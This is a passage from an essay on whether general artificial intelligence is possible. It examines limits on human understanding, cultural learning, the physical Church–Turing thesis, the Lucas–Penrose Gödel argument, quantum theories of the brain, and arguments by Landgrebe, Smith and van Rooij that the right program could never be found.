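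LeCun's view leaves even more room for machines to surpass people. If people are mediocre at chess by any objective standard, they may be mediocre at many other things that no program yet does well. LeCun and his colleagues want researchers to aim for systems that can learn to beat people at any human task, and to do useful tasks that people cannot, and to judge these systems by how fast they learn. They expect specialized systems to reach that level first, and their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not fold our laundry. On this view, a machine could be far better than us in some respects and worse in others, with no single point at which it overtook us. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues for much the same picture, in which one system combines brilliant insights with mistakes that few people would make.

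### Whether anything is beyond human understanding

Some of the limits on Chollet's list matter less once people have tools. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers in your head is almost impossible, but anyone who remembers long multiplication can do it on paper. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional solid, yet in the 1850s the Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli worked out that there are exactly six regular ones, the counterparts of solids such as the cube.

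Deutsch thinks this is true of every limit on human understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can create an explanation of anything that has one. He compares minds to computers. Once a computer can run any program, extra kinds of instruction may make it faster but do not let it compute anything new. Similarly, Deutsch thinks a mind that can create explanations in an open-ended way can reach all of them, so another mind could be better only in speed and memory, and we can add both with machines. He regards the claim that we can never understand some part of nature as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

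The analogy is weaker than it looks, because Turing proved that universal computers exist but nobody has proved anything comparable about explanation. Deutsch himself says that we do not yet know how people create explanations. Even if a person could, with enough time and paper, work through every step of a more powerful mind's program, that would not show that the person could understand what that mind understands. The man in Searle's Chinese room follows a program in this way without understanding any Chinese.

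The philosopher Colin McGinn holds the opposite view. In 1989 he described a mind as "cognitively closed" to something if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it, as a monkey cannot grasp electrons. McGinn argued that the link between brain and consciousness is closed to us. We find experiences by looking inwards, but this doesn't show us the brain, and examining brain tissue doesn't show us experiences. He thought theories based on observing brains would only introduce more physical concepts. He believed the link was natural, but that understanding it might take a different sort of mind.

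Noam Chomsky reached a similar view from his work on language. Children learn their first language quickly from patchy evidence, and he thinks this is because the mind comes prepared for languages of a certain kind. The same preparation would make other kinds of language very hard to learn. Chomsky thinks our ability to do science works the same way, and he separates problems, which we can hope to solve, from mysteries, which we can't. His example is a rat, which can learn to turn right at every second fork in a maze but can never learn to turn right at every fork whose number is prime.

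The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey cannot even ask questions about electrons, while people can ask how the brain produces consciousness, which suggests that they are not in the monkey's position. This is a good point about questions we can already ask, but it does not apply to questions that nobody has thought of, and there may be many of those if McGinn is right in general.

I doubt that anyone can settle this now. We know of no truth that is definitely beyond our understanding, and we might not recognise one if it existed. But the two views lead to different expectations about minds more capable than ours. If Deutsch is right, anything such a mind discovered could be explained to us, given enough patience. Our limits of speed and memory would still matter a lot. A mind that worked a million times faster than a person would do a century of thinking in about 53 minutes,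 and we might never catch up with its explanations. If McGinn and Chomsky are right, a differently built mind could understand things that no explanation could make us understand. That would not prove that anyone could build such a mind, and a faithful copy of a human brain would share our blind spots.

### How much people owe to culture

No single brain invented chess or the Boeing 747, which Hassabis gave as examples of what brains can do. Chess developed from an Indian game of about the sixth century, and the queen gained its modern moves only in the fifteenth. A 747 has about six million parts, and none of its engineers could have designed them all.

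The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that most human abilities are like this. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he attributes our success as a species to people copying one another, keeping what works and adding small improvements, so that each generation starts with more than the last. Researchers call the result cumulative culture. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarizes Henrich's view as the claim that adaptive intelligence belongs to the collective brain rather than the individual mind.

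Some of Henrich's best evidence comes from lost explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They learned from the Yandruwandha to make flour from a fern called nardoo, but they probably didn't copy the careful preparation that made it safe to live on. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills ate plenty of nardoo, grew weaker and died. John King, a member of their party, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Neither Burke nor Wills lacked intelligence, but they would have needed to discover in weeks what other people had learned over many generations.

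*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports a controlled comparison of 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, all given the same set of tests. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger or choosing a tool. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching a demonstration. On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tests, the children got about 74% right and the apes about 35%. It seems that children of that age are no better than chimpanzees at working out how things behave, but much better at learning from others.

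The comparison was not quite fair. A human ran the tests, which may have helped the children on the social tests, and the children had already had two years of human company. Results from toddlers also can't show that adults reason no better than apes. But the results fit with evidence from longer periods. People with brains about as large as ours were alive more than 100,000 years ago, and for most of that time nobody farmed, wrote or did algebra. Changes in the brain probably don't explain what has happened in the last 5,000 years. Average IQ scores have also risen within living memory, much too fast for genes to be the cause.

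Culture cannot be the whole explanation, though. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a baby chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raised her alongside their son Donald for nine months. At first Gua did better than him at several practical tasks, but she never learned to speak. Viki, a chimpanzee that another couple raised in the 1940s, learned about four words after years of training. Both had much of what a human child gets from its surroundings but could not learn from it as a child does. So the human brain does contribute something special, and according to Henrich a large part of it is the ability to learn what other people know.

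The existence argument still holds, because parents, teachers and books are as physical as neurons. But its example of general intelligence is now a brain that grew up in a society, and we have very little idea what a brain would do alone. An emulation of an adult's brain would already contain what that adult had learned, but an emulation of a newborn's would need years of company and schooling, or some substitute for them, as Chalmers allowed.

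How much of human intelligence lies in the brain also affects what we should expect from minds more intelligent than ours. Much of the difference between a modern physicist and a hunter-gatherer comes from what each was taught, so it tells us little about the effect of a better brain. But a machine might surpass any one person just by learning more of what people already know. Someone who reads a book a week for sixty years reads 3,120 books, while the Library of Congress has more than 25 million. A machine that read them all would still miss the skills that nobody has managed to write down.

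It is harder to say whether every general intelligence needs a society because, as Bakshi points out, human beings are a sample of one. There is some evidence that a group can do without a ready-made culture, at least for language. When Nicaragua opened schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, most pupils arrived with only the home-made gestures they used with their families. The teachers had little success teaching them to lip-read Spanish. The children combined their gestures in the playgrounds and on the buses, and within a few years the younger ones had turned them into a new language with its own grammar.

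## Whether a brain can do anything a computer cannot

The Nicaraguan children built their language with physical brains. That is enough to establish the second premise of the existence argument, but not the fourth, that a computer could simulate a brain's processes closely enough to respond as a person would. Physical laws might allow a process that no computer can reproduce, and brains might use it. Turing did not rule this out in 1936, though people often assume he did. A few mathematicians and physicists think human mathematics shows that brains use such a process.

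### Two theses with similar names

The Church–Turing thesis is about what people can calculate by following rules. In the 1930s, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. They used what logicians call effective methods, such as long division. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, an effective method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, gives the answer in a finite number of steps and requires no insight.

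Turing defended the thesis by considering how a clerk works. A clerk can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance, changes one symbol at a time and looks only a limited distance along the page for the next. The clerk's next step depends on the symbols in view and on the clerk's state of mind, and the number of possible states is finite. A Turing machine can imitate every one of these steps. Other logicians started from quite different definitions of calculation and arrived at the same set of solvable problems. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, judge such arguments more than enough to establish the thesis, although the arguments are not a mathematical proof.

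The physical Church–Turing thesis covers every physical system, so it needs evidence other than Turing's argument, which relied on the limits of a clerk's eyesight and memory. Those limits do not apply to a system such as a thunderstorm. Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three versions of the physical thesis, from modest to "super-bold", and conclude that nobody knows whether any of them is true.

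In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) examines the argument that because the brain is a mechanism and Turing machines can compute anything computable, a Turing machine can do whatever a brain does. Following Copeland, he calls this the Church–Turing fallacy. One of his examples comes from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who wrote in 1990 that a computer with the right program and enough memory and time could compute any "rule-governed" function. But exact rules determine whether a given program will ever stop, and Turing proved that no Turing machine can work out the answer for every program. A process in the brain could likewise follow exact laws and still be beyond what a computer can do. Turing's work therefore does not establish the Churchlands' claim about brains, though they may still be right.

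In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed that a universal computing machine working by finite means could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Working by finite means requires each step to involve only a finite part of the machine and to follow a rule that someone could write out in full. Deutsch regarded this proposal as a principle of physics, like the conservation of energy. No single measurement could refute it, but physicists would have to give it up if a well-tested theory contradicted it. He pointed out that even pocket calculators exist only because the laws of physics happen to permit devices that add and multiply.

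Turing's machine does not satisfy this principle in a world that obeys Newton's laws, because a thrown ball can have any speed on a continuous scale and a machine that works with separate symbols cannot represent every such speed exactly. Deutsch therefore described a quantum computer, which uses the fact that very small things can be in a combination of several states at once. He argued that it satisfied the principle as far as anyone knew. It could do some tasks faster than Turing's machine, but when it computes a definite answer from whole numbers, it can solve only the problems that Turing's machine can.

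Piccinini doubts that computers can even approximate every physical system. No program can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a tiny error in the starting conditions grows exponentially, so a simulation soon parts company with the real thing. These are sound objections to prediction, but imitation doesn't require prediction, as Turing's example of π showed. A weather model cannot tell us whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but it can produce a year of weather that a Parisian would find quite ordinary. (Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who accept that the brain is physical, draw on chaos for a different argument, about whether anyone could write the program.)

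To defeat the fourth premise, then, a process would have to be uncomputable and also affect what people say and do. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, cite the work of Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who showed that some equations of the kind used in physics have exact solutions that no digital computer can compute. In one of their examples, a computer can calculate the shape of a wave at the start but not its shape a moment later. The example depends on infinitely fine detail in the starting wave, which the jostling of molecules in a warm brain would blur. Other proposals involve a traveller who falls into a special kind of black hole while a computer left outside runs forever and signals its result. Piccinini sees little reason to think that neurons have such resources. In a later paper, *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis* (2011), he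 adds that an uncomputable process should count against the modest version of the thesis only if a finite observer could use it to get answers, and that nobody has shown this for any of the proposed examples.

### How many states a brain can have

One argument for the fourth premise doesn't require knowing which laws the brain follows. In 1980 Judson Webb argued that a person has only finitely many internal states and can tell apart only finitely many situations, so a Turing machine could match the person's behaviour. Piccinini objected that Webb had borrowed these limits from Turing's account of the clerk. Someone doing a sum needs only finitely many states of mind, but neuroscientists describe the voltage across a nerve cell as continuous, with infinitely many possible values. Webb needed a reason from physics to think the number of states is finite, and he didn't give one.

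The physicist Jacob Bekenstein published one the following year. He argued from the behaviour of black holes that a region of limited size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information:

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

- I is the information in bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to describe everything in the region completely.
- R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the region.
- E is the total energy inside, including the energy equivalent of its mass.
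- ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects.
- c is the speed of light.
- ln 2, about 0.69, converts the result into bits.

A 1.5-kilogram brain would fit into a sphere with a radius of about 6.7 centimetres, so the Bekenstein bound limits it to about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits of information. The brain therefore has at most 2 to the power of 2.6 × 10⁴² distinguishable states. Nobody has tested the bound by experiment, but in 2008 Horacio Casini proved a version of it within quantum field theory.

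If a brain has a finite number of states, and a person's senses take in a finite amount during a lifetime, then a finite table could list what the brain does next for every state and input. Where the brain acts at random, the table could give the odds of each outcome, rounded so slightly that nobody would notice. A program can contain such a table, so a computer with enough memory could match the brain's behaviour whatever physical laws produced it.

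This is consistent with Turing's proof that some problems have no computable solution, because his proof concerns problems made up of infinitely many questions. There are only finitely many programs of a thousand digits or fewer, and each either stops eventually or doesn't. Some program therefore prints a complete and correct list of which ones stop, even if nobody could ever find out which program it is. A person also faces only finitely many questions in a lifetime.

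Like Block's list of conversations, the table would be too large to exist, and anyone persuaded by Block would not call it intelligent. The argument from finite states removes a mathematical obstacle, but it doesn't show that physics permits the machine.

A smaller machine would store only the brain's present state and the laws that turn it into the next one, which again raises the question of whether those laws are computable. If they are, the machine would be finite, but a memory holding as many bits as Bekenstein's limit allows, with one silicon atom per bit, would still weigh about 120 trillion tonnes. An ordinary computer would need far more memory if it had to track every quantum combination of states. A useful simulation could presumably leave out nearly all of this detail. A slight fever, for example, changes the motion of every molecule in the brain, yet people with one can still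 multiply. But the bound does not show which details matter, so estimates of the computing speed needed to simulate a brain depend on the study of neurons instead.

### Gödel's theorem and the argument of Lucas and Penrose

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of mechanical rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. A set of rules is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows human minds to be more than machines, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline it goes:

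1. Suppose that a machine, M, prints exactly those statements of arithmetic that a certain mathematician could ever prove.
2. From M's program we can construct a statement, G, which amounts to "M never prints G". Gödel found a way to code statements and proofs as numbers, so this claim about a machine is also a claim about arithmetic.
3. If M printed G, then G would be false. M can do enough arithmetic to verify what it has printed, so it would print the denial of G as well, and it would be inconsistent.
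4. A consistent M therefore never prints G. That is what G asserts, so G is true.
5. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
6. The mathematician has proved something that M never prints, which contradicts the first step. The same reasoning works for any machine, so no machine can match the mathematician.

Steps two to four are sound mathematics, and most critics attack the fifth. The mathematician has proved only that G is true *if M is consistent*, and M can prove that too. To drop the "if", the mathematician has to know that M is consistent. But M is supposed to contain everything the mathematician could ever prove. Its program might run to billions of lines, and nobody could tell by reading it whether it would ever produce a contradiction.

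The record of mathematicians does not support the reply that M must be consistent because mathematicians are. Gottlob Frege spent years on a system of logic from which he hoped to derive arithmetic. In 1902, when the second volume was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him pointing out a contradiction in the system. Church published a new system of logic in 1932, and two of his students proved it inconsistent within three years. Gödel also proved that a consistent machine of the kind in the argument cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians have so far been unable to prove their own consistency, which is what we would expect if they were consistent machines.

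Lucas answered that people correct their contradictions when they find them, whereas an inconsistent machine would go on to print every statement, since anything follows from a contradiction. That is true of a machine that applies the textbook rules of logic without checking for contradictions. But a programmer could write one that withdraws a claim when it finds a contradiction, much as Frege did.

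Turing had considered this "mathematical objection" in 1950. He said that people often give wrong answers, so they have no right to be very pleased when a machine gives one. He had told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He also argued in 1950 that someone who outwits one machine with its own G has not outwitted all machines, because another machine might answer that question correctly.

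The mathematician Yasha Savelyev presents the difficulty as a conversation in *Non-computability of Human Intelligence* (2018). An experimenter gives a man the specification of a machine and tells him that it computes everything he says. The man is confident that everything he asserts is true, so he concludes that the machine asserts only truths and that its Gödel sentence, G, must also be true. The experimenter asks whether he is now asserting G. He has to say no, because he has only the experimenter's word that the machine is a copy of him.

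Penrose saw the problem and later tried a version in which the mathematician merely supposes, "I am M". He argued that if I am M and assert only truths, then the rules of M combined with this supposition also lead only to truths. I can then construct a new Gödel statement for the combined rules and see that it is true, although those rules cannot prove it, so the supposition must be false. Chalmers replied in 1995 that the argument wrongly assumes we can be certain of our own soundness. He showed that this certainty alone leads to a contradiction, whether or not the reasoner is a machine.

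Savelyev offers a variant that uses only Turing machines, without Gödel's theorem. It requires the person to be reliable about one narrow matter rather than about everything. He proves that, in a certain simple physical set-up, at least one human being cannot be both computable and sound in this limited sense. Someone who thinks that brains are computable can accept the proof and conclude that people are not sound, even in the limited sense. Savelyev also says that his proof does not contradict Turing's expectation that a machine could fool a given interrogator for a limited time.

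That concession matters a great deal for the fourth premise, which concerns only how a machine responds. Lucas and Penrose compare M with everything a mathematician could prove given unlimited time, but a real mathematician produces a finite number of proofs, and some program could print them all. If the argument worked, it would reveal something remarkable about how mathematicians find proofs, and perhaps about the physics of their brains, but it still wouldn't identify a theorem that a person could prove and no computer could.

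Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve. He preferred the first alternative but did not claim to have proved it. Rapaport (2022) argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable, and that no such argument has been generally accepted, as Turing's result about stopping programs has.

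### Quantum theories of the brain

Penrose argued that mathematicians do something no computer can. Since they do it with their brains, he concluded that some physical process in the brain is uncomputable. Ordinary quantum mechanics wouldn't provide such a process, since even Deutsch's quantum computer solves only the problems that a Turing machine can solve. Penrose therefore had to propose new physics.

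He started from an old puzzle. A small particle can be in a combination of two positions at once, which physicists call a superposition, but nobody ever sees a chair in two places. Penrose suggested that gravity makes the difference. When an object is in two arrangements at once, its gravity bends space in two different ways, and he thinks that this is unstable and collapses into a single arrangement after a time of roughly

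τ ≈ ħ / E

where E measures the difference between the two gravitational fields. The larger the mass involved, the sooner the collapse. For a chair it would happen far too quickly for anyone to notice, whereas a single electron could stay in superposition almost indefinitely. Penrose also thinks that an uncomputable law might decide which arrangement wins, though neither he nor anyone else has written such a law down.

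The American anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this could happen in the microtubules of neurons. Microtubules, which most cells contain, are hollow tubes about 25 millionths of a millimetre wide, made of a protein called tubulin. They hold the cell in shape and act as tracks for carrying supplies. In the mid-1990s, Penrose and Hameroff proposed that tubulin molecules in many neurons enter a shared superposition, carry out a quantum computation and then collapse together, perhaps forty times a second. They believe that each collapse produces a moment of conscious experience. They also claim that the collapses influence when neurons fire, which is the part that matters for the fourth premise.

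Each superposition would have to last about 25 thousandths of a second. Superpositions are fragile because anything that bumps into the system, such as a passing water molecule, carries away information about its state and destroys the superposition. To limit this process, called decoherence, most quantum computers work in a near-vacuum or close to absolute zero, whereas a brain is warm and wet.

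In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long quantum superpositions would survive in a brain. He got about 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron that was both firing and not firing, and about 10⁻¹³ seconds for a disturbance travelling along a microtubule. Neurons work on timescales of a thousandth to a tenth of a second. Even a thousandth of a second is about ten billion times longer than the microtubule's superposition would last.

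Hameroff, with Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski, published a reply in 2002. They said that Tegmark had analysed a model nobody held, in which a disturbance moving along the tube was in superposition, whereas Penrose and Hameroff had proposed a superposition of protein shapes. With this and related corrections, Tegmark's method gave between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, at least a hundred million times longer than his result but still hundreds of times too short. To close the remaining gap, they suggested that ordered water and a surrounding gel might shield the microtubules, and that the cell's energy supply might sustain the superposition much as power keeps a laser going. These suggestions are physically intelligible, but they needed experimental support that the paper did not supply.

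Two experiments from 2024 have encouraged supporters of the theory. Michael Wiest and his students at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then an anaesthetic gas. The treated rats took about 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex to roll back onto their feet. The result suggests that the gas works partly through microtubules, as Hameroff had long maintained. But microtubules also carry supplies to the synapses, so a drug that affects them could change how a rat responds to anaesthetic without any quantum effect.

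The other experiment looked for a quantum effect directly. Philip Kurian's group at Howard University shone ultraviolet light on tubulin and found that it glowed more efficiently once it had formed microtubules. They attributed this to superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light collectively. Finding it in proteins at room temperature counts against the idea that warm, wet tissue rules out every collective quantum effect. But the flash lasts less than a billionth of a second, and nobody has shown that such flashes affect when a neuron fires.

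Wiest argued in 2025 that the evidence now supports a quantum basis for consciousness in microtubules. Even if he is right, an objection to the fourth premise would also require evidence that the quantum states influence what neurons do and that they follow an uncomputable law. None of these experiments tested for such a law. Without an uncomputable law, the brain would be a quantum computer of some kind. An ordinary computer could still imitate it in principle, though perhaps far too slowly to be useful, and an artificial quantum computer might do so at a reasonable speed.

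Gravitational collapse can be tested on its own. In 2020, physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported that they had looked for the faint radiation that the simplest version of the idea predicts and had not found it. Penrose's own version does not require that radiation, so the result does not rule it out, but his version is also harder to test.

If Penrose were right about everything, the fourth premise would be false in its general form, and nobody could count on a program for an ordinary computer to do all that a brain does. As Chalmers argued, the third premise would be unaffected, because it concerns built systems of any kind. Deutsch pointed out in 1985 that if some physical system depended on an uncomputable function, people could in principle use that system to compute the function. Engineers would then have a new component to work with, and they wouldn't have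 to make it from scratch, since purified tubulin assembles itself into microtubules in a warm test tube.

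## Whether the right program could ever be found

A program that responds as a person would might exist without anyone ever finding it, as with the program that lists which short programs eventually stop running. Several critics of AI accept that the brain is physical, and some accept that a computer could in principle do what it does. They argue that people have no way to obtain the program, either by writing it or by training a machine on examples. If they are right, a thinking computer may be physically possible, but people will never be able to build one.

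### Complex systems and ergodicity

Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher, make the most sweeping argument of this kind. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defends the thesis of their 2022 book, that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour can be described by equations, from complex systems. In a complex system, the parts affect one another, energy flows in and out, the same event can have different effects in different contexts, and the range of possible events changes over time. Brains and their surroundings are complex systems. Computers run programs, which implement mathematical models. If nobody can make an adequate model of a complex system, they argue, no computer will ever reproduce its behaviour, however fast it is.

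The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person rolling it 6,000 times and 6,000 people rolling it once each will both average about 3.5.

Their example of a process that is not ergodic is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. On each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of players grows by 5% a round. But the wealth of a player who wins as often as she loses is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round.

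Suppose everyone starts with £100. After two rounds the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average has risen to £110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected average is about £13,000, while the typical player has about 52p. A few very lucky players hold nearly all the money, so the average is almost useless for predicting what will happen to the others.

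Machine learning also relies on averages, since training adjusts a program until its average error on a set of examples is small. A small average error reliably predicts later performance only if later cases come from the same source in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings never meet this condition, so a program that did well in past conversations may not do well in the next one.

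The gamble doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It is not ergodic, yet a few lines of code can simulate it exactly, and anyone who recorded a few hundred rounds could work out the two multipliers and the odds. They concede that real complex systems are not so simple. Learning would fail in a world whose rules changed in ways that the past gave no clue to, but a process can be non-ergodic without changing in that way. Their formal argument also concerns a program that learns once and then stops. A program that kept learning could adjust to at least some changes, as people do.

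### Three replies to the argument from physics

The usual objection to Landgrebe and Smith is that the brain is a physical system and a computer can simulate any physical system. They accept the first claim but dispute the second.

The objection relies on Deutsch's principle, which is a conjecture and not a theorem. The fourth premise of the existence argument therefore has no proof, but that is not evidence that the premise is false.

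Their second reply is that we lack the information to simulate a brain from the laws of physics. The simulation would need an equation that covers all the brain's parts and an exact description of its starting state. A brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Nobody has the equation or could measure the starting state. Even linking behaviour to much cruder measurements of the brain has proved difficult, and *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, 2025) argues that computational complexity may limit such links.

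This is a good argument that simulating a brain particle by particle is infeasible, but it doesn't show that it is physically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had the equation and the starting state. Their book compares AGI to a perpetual-motion machine, but the laws of physics rule out such a machine, whereas a programmer who happened to type in the right numbers would break no physical law.

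They also argue that an exact simulation of one brain would follow only a single path through a changing world and could not predict that world. But people can't predict it either, including the conversations they will have next year. A simulation that handled each conversation as it came, about as well as the original person, would have the general intelligence that the existence argument is about.

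### Whether a machine needs a model of the brain

Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) reviews Landgrebe and Smith's book and traces much of its argument to the premise that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. Rapaport distinguishes doing what a system does from doing it in the same way. One clerk might sort letters by repeatedly picking out the one with the earliest date, while another slots each letter into place as it arrives, and both finish with the same pile. Likewise, a machine with abilities like ours needn't go through the same steps as our brains.

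A machine also needn't match any particular person. Human ability varies, and the machine only has to fall somewhere within that range. The book requires much more, including exact predictions from a machine that takes over complex tasks from people and the reliability of a mathematical proof from self-driving cars. Rapaport replies that human drivers have never been that reliable. A useful test of a self-driving car is whether it has fewer serious accidents than people do, even if it has some kinds of accident that people don't.

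The word "cannot" is also ambiguous. It may mean that nobody currently knows how to model a complex system, or that no method of doing so could exist. Rapaport finds that the book claims no method could exist but mostly supports only the weaker claim that nobody currently knows one. Turing proved his result about stopping programs by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that it was false, and the book contains no such derivation. It argues instead that a new mathematics of complex systems would have to be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled such an advance out. But failing to imagine an advance doesn't show that it is impossible, since hunter-gatherers could not have imagined the calculus that their descendants invented.

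The argument may also rule out human intelligence, because brains have to cope with the same changing world as machines. What a brain knows comes from its evolution and its own past experience. If past examples could not prepare any system for new situations, they could not have prepared us. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain responds adequately to processes that are not ergodic, even without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence, so some physical system has it. They may be right that the brain doesn't do this by applying a mathematical model, but that leaves open how the brain does it and whether engineers could build something that works the same way. Limits on how well people can model the brain don't answer those questions.

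Rapaport suggests that incomplete models may even be necessary. A balloonist needs to know the temperature and pressure of the gas in the balloon, and calculating the path of every molecule would only distract her. People also act on a very partial picture of the world, often successfully.

He compares the book's argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. The comparison is fair, but he doesn't have a proven alternative. He proposes combining statistical learning with explicit programs for common sense, and perhaps raising a machine among people as we raise a child, but nobody knows yet whether these approaches will work. His review shows that the book has not proved AGI impossible, though its prediction that nobody will manage to build it could still be correct.

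### The universal approximation theorem

A common way to avoid writing the program is to train an artificial neural network, which consists of many simple units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. A mathematical result from 1989, the universal approximation theorem, seems to guarantee that some network could do the job. It covers even a simple network with one layer of units between input and output:

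g(x) = C σ(Ax + b)

- x is the input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each dot in a picture.
- A and b are weights and offsets that turn the input into one total for each unit.
- σ is a fixed curve that turns each unit's total into its output.
- C is another set of weights, which combines the units' outputs.
- g(x) is the network's answer.

The theorem applies to any continuous function (one without sudden jumps) over a closed and bounded range of inputs. For any margin of error, however small, some network of this kind stays within it over the whole range. Almost any curve σ works, as long as it is not a polynomial such as x² + 3x.

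To see why, suppose σ is flat up to some point and then rises in a straight line. Each unit can then add one bend to the network's graph, so the graph is made of straight pieces. Ten equal pieces can approximate x² between 0 and 1 with an error below about 0.0025, and a hundred reduce the error to 0.000025.

The theorem puts no limit on how many units a network may need. If we divide the range of each input into ten parts, a function of a hundred inputs has 10¹⁰⁰ combinations to cover, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many useful functions have enough structure to need far fewer units, but the theorem does not show whether human behaviour is one of them.

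Nor does it show that training would find the right network. Training usually starts with random weights, measures the error on some examples, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. It can get stuck with poor weights. It can also fit every example and still arrive at the wrong function. For example, if we mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, one, two, three, four and five points divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. A function that doubles with each added point fits all five examples, but it gives 32 regions for six points, when the maximum is 31.

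Trained networks make mistakes of this kind. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) describes models that performed perfectly on new examples chosen in the same way as their training data, but did no better than chance on examples chosen differently. Landgrebe and Smith would predict this failure, and they are right that the theorem does not rule it out.

They also object that the theorem assumes a fixed function, whereas people change. This objection is less persuasive. A woman may answer the same question differently after a divorce, but we can count everything that has happened to her so far as part of the input. The function from her whole history to the odds of each possible answer need not change. That function would be enormous, and nobody knows how to learn it exactly, but it is the kind of function the theorem covers if her history is finite.

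Since the theorem establishes that a suitable network exists, the remaining difficulty is finding it. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts the best-known arguments that language models have built-in limits and finds that a surprising number depend on whether a model could learn an ability from a feasible amount of data.

### A claimed proof that learning would take too long

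Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that the right program could not be found. They assume for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, so that a suitable program exists. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She has to find a program that fits in her computer's memory and behaves at least slightly like a person.

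They set a very low standard for "slightly". With a reasonable probability, she must find a program A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, written as a string of 0s and 1s.
- n is the length of that string, which measures how complicated situations can be.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours.
- Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s.
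- |Bₛ| / |B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be one of those.
- ε(n) is a small margin, which may shrink as n grows but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

If there are a hundred possible behaviours and five of them are human-like in each situation, random choice succeeds 5% of the time. If Dr Ingenia's program has to beat chance by 1/n, where n is the number of digits describing a situation, then with 1,000 digits it has to succeed 5.1% of the time.

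They claim that even this is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, which take a thousandth of a second on a computer that does a billion steps a second. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

The proof depends on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of digits, each with the label 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gets every label right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara published a proof in 2022 that this is intractable, given a widely believed but unproved assumption about hard problems. The argument then runs:

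1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run it many times and test the resulting programs on fresh strings.
4. If the best of them clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If none does, no good program exists.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So she has no fast learning method.

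Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human in casual tests but will fail badly in a vast number of situations. They do not deny that a thinking computer is possible in principle.

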